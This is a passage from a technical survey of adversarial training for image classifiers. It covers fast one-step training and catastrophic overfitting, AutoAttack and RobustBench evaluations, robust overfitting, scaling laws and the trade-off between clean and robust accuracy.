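Compared with an epoch of free training, an epoch of FGSM takes twice as long, because the attack needs its own backward pass, and an epoch of PGD takes eight times as long. Training with the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes. The new schedule, faster arithmetic and a different network cut that to 17.5 minutes, a factor of about 280, and replacing PGD with FGSM made training another 2.8 times faster.

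On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues used FGSM to train a ResNet-50 for 15 epochs on four graphics cards, starting with small images and ending with full-sized ones. Training took 12.1 hours, and the model reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255. Free training reached 43.3% in 52.2 hours, or about 39 hours with mixed precision, but had higher clean accuracy (64.4% compared with 60.9%). At ε = 4/255, FGSM training reached 30.2% under PGD and free training 31.1%, and free training's clean accuracy was five points higher.

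### Collapse within an epoch

The zeros in the CIFAR-10 results come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained with a one-step attack becomes reasonably robust and then, within an epoch or two, loses all resistance to PGD while still resisting the training attack.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked this collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) on 1,000 held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network remained robust to FGSM. In three 100-epoch runs, the collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21.

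Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights more often. The steep part of the fall lasted only 75 minibatches, about a fifth of an epoch. Two sets of weights saved 100 minibatches apart, one on each side of the fall, compare as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

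Of the images that the network had classified robustly, about 16% failed at least 100 minibatches before the median image. These tended to be images on which the correct class had only a small lead over the others, even without an attack. A second, independently trained network failed on the images in a partly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### Why the training loss does not show it

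A collapsed network has reached the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017. FGSM no longer produces harmful perturbations, so the training loss stays low while the worst-case loss rises.

Pan measured how little the loss reacts. Alongside the current weights w, the program kept a running average w̄ of past weights. Pan moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights,

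w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), for α from 0 to 1,

and recomputed the training attack at each point. For pairs saved after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its PGD-10 accuracy along this line, most of it beyond α = 0.6. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level throughout, and it was no lower at the collapsed end. Gradient descent therefore has almost no reason to move the weights back along this line.

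### Detecting the collapse

A multi-step attack on a few images reveals most collapses. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one training minibatch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. This preserved some robustness in the runs that had ended at zero without early stopping. Accuracy under PGD was 38.9% with plain FGSM training and 40.4% with random-start training at a step size of 16/255, though clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases.

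A weak test attack can miss a collapse. After one collapse, Pan's network scored 86% under three PGD steps of 2/255 each, higher than before, although PGD-10 defeated it. PGD-10 can also mislead. In one of Pan's later runs, with a different one-step method, PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59%, but accuracy on the test set was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the validation distribution, but that explanation is puzzling because the held-out images were not in the training set.

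Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, propose as a warning signal the cosine similarity between two pixel gradients, one at the random start of the attack and one at the finished adversarial example. This requires almost no extra computation, because the attack already computes the first gradient and the second takes only one more layer in the backward pass that updates the weights. If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients match and the similarity is 1. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the similarity began to fall at update 3,775, about 50 updates before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

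### Curvature and misaligned gradients

In 2020 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion linked the collapse to a failure of FGSM's assumption that the loss is nearly linear around each image. They measured this linearity by gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradient with respect to the pixels at an image and the same gradient at a random point nearby.

The timing of the collapse fits their explanation. In the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, gradient alignment also began to fall at update 3,775. In three of Pan's runs, the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 updates, and PGD-10 accuracy dropped only afterward.

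Teymourian and colleagues also attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy was low at 2/255 but high again at 6/255. When they reversed the direction of the steps, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The loss therefore rises and falls within the budget, much as in the one-pixel example. They call this "epsilon overfitting" and attribute it to training with perturbations of a single fixed size. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a milder form in 2016, when ImageNet networks trained at one ε resisted only that ε.

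Wong and colleagues had given a similar explanation. FGSM from the clean image moves each value by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. PGD perturbations against their collapsed network did contain more intermediate values. But variety of size can't be all that matters, because FGSM that starts from the previous minibatch's perturbation reached 42.37% in their own experiments. If its first perturbation is zero, as in free training, steps of ε followed by clipping also produce only −ε, 0 and ε, apart from pixels near black or white.

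A direct test is to penalize misaligned gradients during training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, found that a network trained with this penalty kept 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. But at 16/255, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found that networks trained with the penalty collapsed in all three runs and ended at 0%. The penalty may have been too weak for that perturbation budget. Curvature reliably accompanies the collapse and seems to begin before it, but this doesn't explain why training makes the loss curved.

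### Perturbations that lower the loss

As the loss becomes curved, FGSM starts to overshoot, and some of its perturbations give a lower loss than the clean image, as +8 does in the one-pixel example. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the resulting images "abnormal adversarial examples", links them closely to the start of the collapse, and reports that suppressing them can prevent it. In Lin's account, training on them further distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them.

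Such a loop would explain why the collapse is so fast, but probably not how it starts. In the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, gradient alignment fell before the share of abnormal examples rose. Suppressing abnormal examples also does not always prevent the collapse. A method that combines suppression with larger random noise scored 47.4% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in the FastAT benchmark. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with small images, it averaged only 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which suggests that most runs failed.

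### A trigger learned by accident

A backdoor attack adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM training accidentally creates a weak trigger. FGSM computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation may contain a faint pattern typical of the class, which the network learns to recognise through a separate pathway. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2016.

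To test this, they added a term to the training loss that pushes each perturbation pattern away from the average pattern of its class. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255 normally ended at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but with the new term it ended at 14.8%.

Other measurements fit the idea less well. The perturbation patterns of different classes were clearly distinct while the network was still robust, but overlapped almost completely after the collapse. If the network were using the perturbation to identify the class, the reverse should happen. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is weak and makes up only a small part of the perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although a shared trigger should make them more alike.

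They also found that collapsed networks had some weights far larger than the average in their layer, and that penalizing these outliers kept training stable. Pan's measurements suggest that the damage is more widespread. Restoring earlier values in the one-fifth of weight arrays that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The two results are not directly comparable, since Pan used half the budget and plain FGSM.

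The success of a remedy is weak evidence for the theory behind it. Adding random noise, aligning gradients, suppressing outliers and even running an epoch of ordinary training on clean images can all prevent or interrupt a collapse, and they can't each be removing its only cause.

### Weights that drift

Pan suggests that random variation between minibatches could carry the weights towards the collapsed network, because the training loss is almost flat along that line and nothing pulls them back. Averaging the weights over many updates would cancel most of this drift, so resetting them to their running average should restore robustness.

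The averaged weights stayed robust during the collapse, with 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. This is less surprising given how slowly the average changes. Each update moves it only 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so the last 75 minibatches contribute less than 4% of it. Longer runs from the FastAT benchmark are better evidence. In 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the average did not collapse within 100 epochs, and in the other 4 it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did.

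Resetting also worked for one kind of training, a one-step method Pan built that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of its four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without resets. None of four collapsed with a reset whenever PGD-10 accuracy fell more than 8 points below its best. Resetting at a fixed epoch saved one of the failing runs almost as well, so the benefit comes from the reset itself, not the detector. Pan concedes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

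Plain FGSM training did not recover in this way. Resets left it at 38.3% under AutoAttack, about the same as choosing the best saved weights, because the average drifted along with the weights. Pan concludes that the drift in plain FGSM training has a constant direction. This limits the theory, which assumes random drift, because Pan measured the flat loss in plain FGSM training. Random drift also seems unlikely to make three runs collapse within three epochs of one another. The flat loss explains well why a collapsed network stays collapsed, but something else seems to push plain FGSM training toward collapse.

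### How the remedies change the minibatch step

N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the smallest change to the step. It draws the random start from a range wider than the budget ε and does not clip the result, so the training perturbations can exceed ε. The number of passes through the network stays the same.

Gradient-alignment training keeps the attack and adds a term to the loss that rewards a high value of

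cos(∇ₓL at x, ∇ₓL at x + η),

where η is a random perturbation. Updating the weights then requires the derivative of a gradient, which takes a further backward pass through the gradient computation. In the FastAT benchmark, this made training on CIFAR-10 nearly three times as long as plain FGSM training.

Other methods choose a better starting point for the perturbation. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes several that store each image's perturbation from earlier epochs and start from it. One of these, FGSM-PGI, needed 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM.

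You and Lee themselves leave the attack alone and replace the loss. If z and z′ are the network's logits on the clean and the perturbed image, they minimise

L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

Cross-entropy has bounded curvature as a function of the logits, so this expression is an upper bound on the loss on the perturbed image. Minimising it also discourages large changes in the logits. The bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack produces, not to the worst one within the budget.

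Adaptive methods change the size of the gradient step. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how far the attack can go before the loss turns down again. Let g be the pixel gradient at the random start and p its signs. If the loss is quadratic, a step of size α changes it by

α‖g‖₁ + ½α²·pᵀHp,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. When the loss curves downwards along p, the maximum is at α = −‖g‖₁/pᵀHp. Computing H would take far too long, but the gradient g′ at the adversarial example reveals what is needed, since g′ = g + αHp for the step just taken. The best step is then that α divided by 1 − r, where r = p·g′/‖g‖₁. The ratio r is 1 if the loss is a straight line and falls as the gradient changes.

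One SORA update goes as follows:

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε, and compute g.
2. Move each pixel value in the direction sign(g) by a random amount between 0 and α*.
3. Clip the image to the valid pixel range, but not to the budget.
4. Backpropagate once for the weight gradient and g′, and update the weights.
5. Update a running average v of the ratio r, and set α* = 0.02/(1 − v), with a maximum of 2ε, for the next minibatch.

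The formula uses the constant 0.02 instead of the last step size. With ε = 8/255, α* stays at its maximum of 16/255 until v falls below about 0.68, and is about 5/255 at v = 0. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum for almost all of training, so the method hardly adapted there, but α* changed constantly on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. Removing the adaptive step lowered PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random step size for each pixel value lowered it only to 45.4%, which is weak support for the idea that varied perturbations prevent the collapse.

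The gap between methods was also large on PathMNIST. At 8/255, SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and the suppression of abnormal examples each scored 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues used settings from earlier papers for the rival methods, which could have disadvantaged them. They report that a search for better settings either failed on PathMNIST or found settings that did much worse on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, the scores were closer, at 18.6% for SORA, 15.5% for N-FGSM and 17.2% for the suppression of abnormal examples.

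### Twenty-one methods under common conditions

Papers on fast training have used different networks, schedules and data, so their scores are hard to compare. For the FastAT benchmark, Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods and trained each one three times for 100 epochs, without extra data. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and a close relative of it for Tiny-ImageNet. The budget was 8/255. The table shows ten of the methods:

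| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, minutes | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 | 21.8% | 13.5% |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| Gradient alignment | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 | 25.4% | 17.9% |
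| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 30 | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 | 26.9% | 19.8% |

FGSM-RS-CS adds a constraint that keeps the loss from changing abruptly during training. LIET removes label information from the perturbations, and NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images across a whole minibatch.

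Plain FGSM scores well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the weights with the best PGD-10 accuracy from each run, usually from before the collapse. The scores therefore measure how robust a network becomes before it fails and partly hide how often training collapses. The instability still shows in the standard deviation between runs, which was 5.3 points for random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10.

The last row, PGD with weight averaging, is the fair reference for PGD. Pan and Yao write that they averaged the weights in every method, but they list PGD both with and without averaging, so the row without it evidently lacks a technique that the one-step methods used. Averaging adds about six points on CIFAR-10, and most of the apparent wins over PGD in the benchmark disappear once PGD uses it too.

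NuAT is the best one-step method on CIFAR-10 but fails on both harder datasets. Pan traces the same failure in his own method to the strength of a penalty borrowed from NuAT. His method scored 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with the penalty at full strength, and 27.2% with it at less than a third of that strength and a second penalty increased. The times in the table don't include the training runs needed for this tuning. Pan, the benchmark's lead author, also helped develop LIET, so he has a stake in one of the benchmark's best results.

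### The budgets at which one step is enough

At 8/255 on small images, the best one-step methods now match PGD training in robust accuracy. LIET is half a point behind averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 and level with it on Tiny-ImageNet, with less than half the training time. Pan's method with resets equaled averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 (both 50.5%) and scored slightly higher on CIFAR-100 (27.2% vs. 26.9%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.5% vs. 19.8%), with roughly half the training time.

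These methods give up some clean accuracy. LIET classified 50.5% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, against 57.6% for averaged PGD. On CIFAR-10, the four runs of Pan's method had clean accuracies between 79.3% and 80.6%, against 82.4% for averaged PGD. Neither the original random-start FGSM nor free training matches PGD at this budget.

There is less evidence at smaller budgets. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM training only with free training, not with PGD training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a large budget on an easy dataset, their FGSM-trained network scored 88.8% under PGD attack and their PGD-trained network scored 89.9%.

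Zhao and colleagues tested one-step training on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. Random-start FGSM ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding their penalty on outlying weights raised this to 15.7%. The same penalty reached 22.2% when combined with a method that starts from stored perturbations, with a clean accuracy of 65.3%. These results show that one-step training can avoid collapse at this budget, but the comparison did not include a PGD-trained network, so it does not show how much robustness one-step training loses relative to PGD training.

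## 2018–2026: how much accuracy survives the strongest attacks

Between 2017 and 2025, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 rose from 44% to about 75%, measured with the same set of attacks. Before 2020 researchers had no common test, and many greatly overestimated their defences because they used attacks that were too weak. Much of the later gain came from larger networks and millions of synthetic training images. Even the best robust networks usually make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks do.

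### Seven of nine defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defences from papers just accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but did not prove it. Athalye and colleagues report that seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking, which means their design left attackers without a useful gradient. New attacks designed around this obstacle defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

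Some of these defences processed the image with an operation that has no useful derivative. The attacker can run the real operation on the forward pass and a smooth approximation on the backward pass, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the operation is a filter that barely changes the image, the approximation can return its input unchanged. Other defences altered the image or the network at random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A few ran a long computation on each image before classifying it. This made the gradient vanish or explode, and the attacker has to rewrite the problem in other variables.

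Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a gradient attack is failing:

- A one-step attack causes more errors than a multi-step attack.
- A transfer attack causes more errors than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not cause more errors.

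The networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained with one-step attacks in 2016 had shown some of these signs.

PGD training was one of the two defences that did not depend on unusable gradients. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031, no lower than they had measured themselves. The other defence, Na and colleagues' cascade training, kept 15% against perturbations of up to half that size.

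### AutoAttack

PGD can overestimate a network's robustness even when the defense does not obfuscate gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and, in a run of 100 steps, checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged.

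PGD can fail when it uses cross-entropy, because that loss depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a network gives four classes logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all its logits by 100 would not change its answer on any image, but the probability of the second class would fall to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero and PGD stops changing the image. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant.

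They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, whatever the scale. It becomes positive once the network answers wrongly.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

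| Attack | Needs gradients | Search |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Yes | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD with a targeted form of DLR | Yes | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes |
| FAB | Yes | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, looking for the smallest perturbation that works |
| Square Attack | No | Up to 5,000 queries with random changes |

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step PGD attack with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. APGD, which adapts its step size, lowered this only to 54.00% with cross-entropy, but to 48.53% with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.

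RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under another attack if that has lowered it further. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, less than two points below the 45.8% they reported under 20-step PGD. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, with clean accuracies of 89% to 94%, score below 1.5%.

### An attack built for one defence

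Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every defence, as MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after adversarial training, showed in 2024. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small changes caused by an attack. It also makes the derivative zero for those values, so a gradient attack loses information.

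The adapted attack in the last column is APGD with BPDA, which uses an approximation in place of the missing derivative. The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench as of April 2026, and the last row comes from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list.

| Base network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
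| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappears. The operator may not have weakened the networks, since the scores without it are also only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Other defences lost more accuracy. One defence added a differential-equation block to a robust network, and its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker also used perturbations computed on the network without the block.

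The 75.28% still circulates. *VanillaBench* uses AutoAttack scores alone and therefore names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

### The leading results

The table shows CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255. The first two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width factor. All rows except the last are from RobustBench.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
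|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and led the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. The last row is a vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Wu, Song and colleagues ran AutoAttack on it themselves, and RobustBench did not list it. According to *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench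 dates from 2024, so the leaderboard no longer covers the latest work.

The usual budget on ImageNet is 4/255. The top RobustBench entry listed in *VanillaBench* is a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse added. It scores 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack, but the AutoAttack figure may be too high for the same reason as on CIFAR.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, report 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. They trained ViT-g, a transformer with a billion parameters, on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on 112 × 112 pixel images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network, using the small images cut computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from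 54.5% to 52.5%. Skipping the final stage lowered accuracy to 39.3%.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks become much less robust on new images if training continues too long, even as the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. This effect, called robust overfitting, occurred on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), under both L∞ and L2 budgets. In ordinary training, by contrast, large networks can usually train for as long as possible without much harm to their test accuracy.

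The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice and colleagues also tried regularisation and data augmentation, and found that no single remedy did significantly better than early stopping.

Robust overfitting is a different problem from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training. In catastrophic overfitting, the training attack fails and the network loses nearly all resistance to PGD within an epoch or two. Robust overfitting also affects networks trained with multi-step attacks, but it develops more slowly and leaves much of the robustness in place. The two can be distinguished by running PGD on the training images. A network with robust overfitting still classifies the attacked images well because it has learned to resist attacks on those images, while a network that has overfitted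 catastrophically misclassifies them.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that some large networks fit every perturbed training image and are still robust on new images, provided that the classes are well separated and the data and perturbation budget meet certain other conditions. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it does not show that gradient descent will find one.

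### Synthetic images, larger networks and averaged weights

More training images make it harder to fit each one individually. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers generate more with diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Wu and colleagues varied the synthetic share of the training data for a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, drawing on 50 million generated images:

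| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping, so robust overfitting probably lowered the score in the first row and made the benefit look larger than it is. Still, the 17-point gain is far larger than early stopping usually provides. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a WideResNet entirely on synthetic images, with no real CIFAR-10 images, and it scored 71.7% under AutoAttack, almost as high as the best mixture.

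The quality of the synthetic images also matters. Between 2021 and 2023, the accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 under attack rose from 66.11% to 70.69% with half as many synthetic images, generated by a better diffusion model. Other training details may have contributed.

Larger networks keep more accuracy under attack when trained on the same data. In a 2021 paper, three networks trained with 100 million synthetic images scored 58.63% (PreActResNet-18), 63.44% (WideResNet-28-10) and 66.11% (WideResNet-70-16) under AutoAttack. For transformers, training longer helped about as much as using a larger network. Wu and colleagues raised ViT-B/2 from 71.31% to 72.52% by training it for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000, while the larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% in 2,000. They reached their record of 74.97% by training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs.

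The third ingredient is weight averaging. Bartoldson and colleagues kept 99.5% of the old average at each update, so the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. The benefit of averaging seems to shrink with more training data. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which used no extra data, averaging added about six points to PGD training. In two RobustBench entries trained with extra data, it raised the score by about one point, from 61.56% to 62.54%.

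### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far such gains could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss under attack with

L(N, D) = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but E remains however large both become. Poorer images raise both B and E.

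With good synthetic images, extra computation is best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Ten times the computation calls for about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, the leading network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network, WideResNet-82-8, on more images. With 300 million synthetic images available, it reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their record of 73.71% took more computation.

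The fitted curve flattens out near 90% accuracy, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics cards. Their best network used a little over 10²¹. The extrapolation is fragile because it spans nine powers of ten and assumes the same kind of network and training throughout. It is better evidence that scaling alone would require an enormous amount of computation than that the limit is exactly 90%.

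### Images that people also misread

To see whether an accuracy limit below 100% makes sense, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 classified each image and gave a confidence level.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of these images correctly. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 is 85.31%.

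The team called an image valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had changed the image to show a recognisable object of that class. The other invalid images no longer showed a clear object. Excluding the invalid images would raise the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

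These results undermine the assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes what a CIFAR-10 image shows. The human score isn't comparable with the network's, because the attack targeted only the network. The study was also small, and its participants had an interest in the result. The close match with the 90% from the scaling law may be a coincidence. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more easily, so the share of invalid images could grow as networks improve.

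### The cost in clean accuracy

The 186 robust models in *VanillaBench* are less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points when only exact architecture matches are counted. About a quarter of the CIFAR models had additional training data, which might also improve an ordinary network, so the comparison may understate how much accuracy those models lose through robust training.

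Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss may be unavoidable. They proved that the two goals conflict in a simple artificial problem, and a version with invented numbers shows why. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
- Each of 900 weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.1 towards the label.

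The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift every weak feature from +0.1 to −0.1, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign under that attack, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here. Suppose one is right on 99% of clean examples. The strong feature indicates the wrong class in 5% of them, and the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of those, so it must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when the two disagree. The attack creates the same disagreement in the other 95% by making the weak features wrong. The classifier still follows them at least 80% of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most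 about 19%.

More data would not help, because the classifier in this argument already has the probabilities. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variation in which the best possible classifier is right on 94.4% of clean examples, while a robust one is right on 88.0% with or without an attack.

Real networks also show some evidence of a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones could usually be fooled by smaller perturbations. Its fitted formula for the average L∞ distance is (4.3·ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5)/100, which falls from 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%.

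The artificial problem shows that clean and robust accuracy can conflict, but not that they conflict as much on photographs. People recognise most perturbed CIFAR-10 images, so the images usually still contain the information needed to classify them. Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together, from 87.14% and 44.04% in 2017 to 95.76% and 74.97% in 2025, which suggests that much of the early loss of clean accuracy came from small networks and too little data. Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that part of the conflict comes from the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same output for every perturbation within the budget, even where the true class probabilities change. None of this shows that the loss can be eliminated, and *VanillaBench* found only two robust models that beat their matched baseline, both by 0.4 points.

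### TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019 to let the trainer control this balance. They divided a network's errors under attack into those it already makes on clean images and those that only the attack causes. For the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, the first group is 12.9% of the test images and the second 43.1%. TRADES has a term for each:

L(θ, x, y) + β·max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

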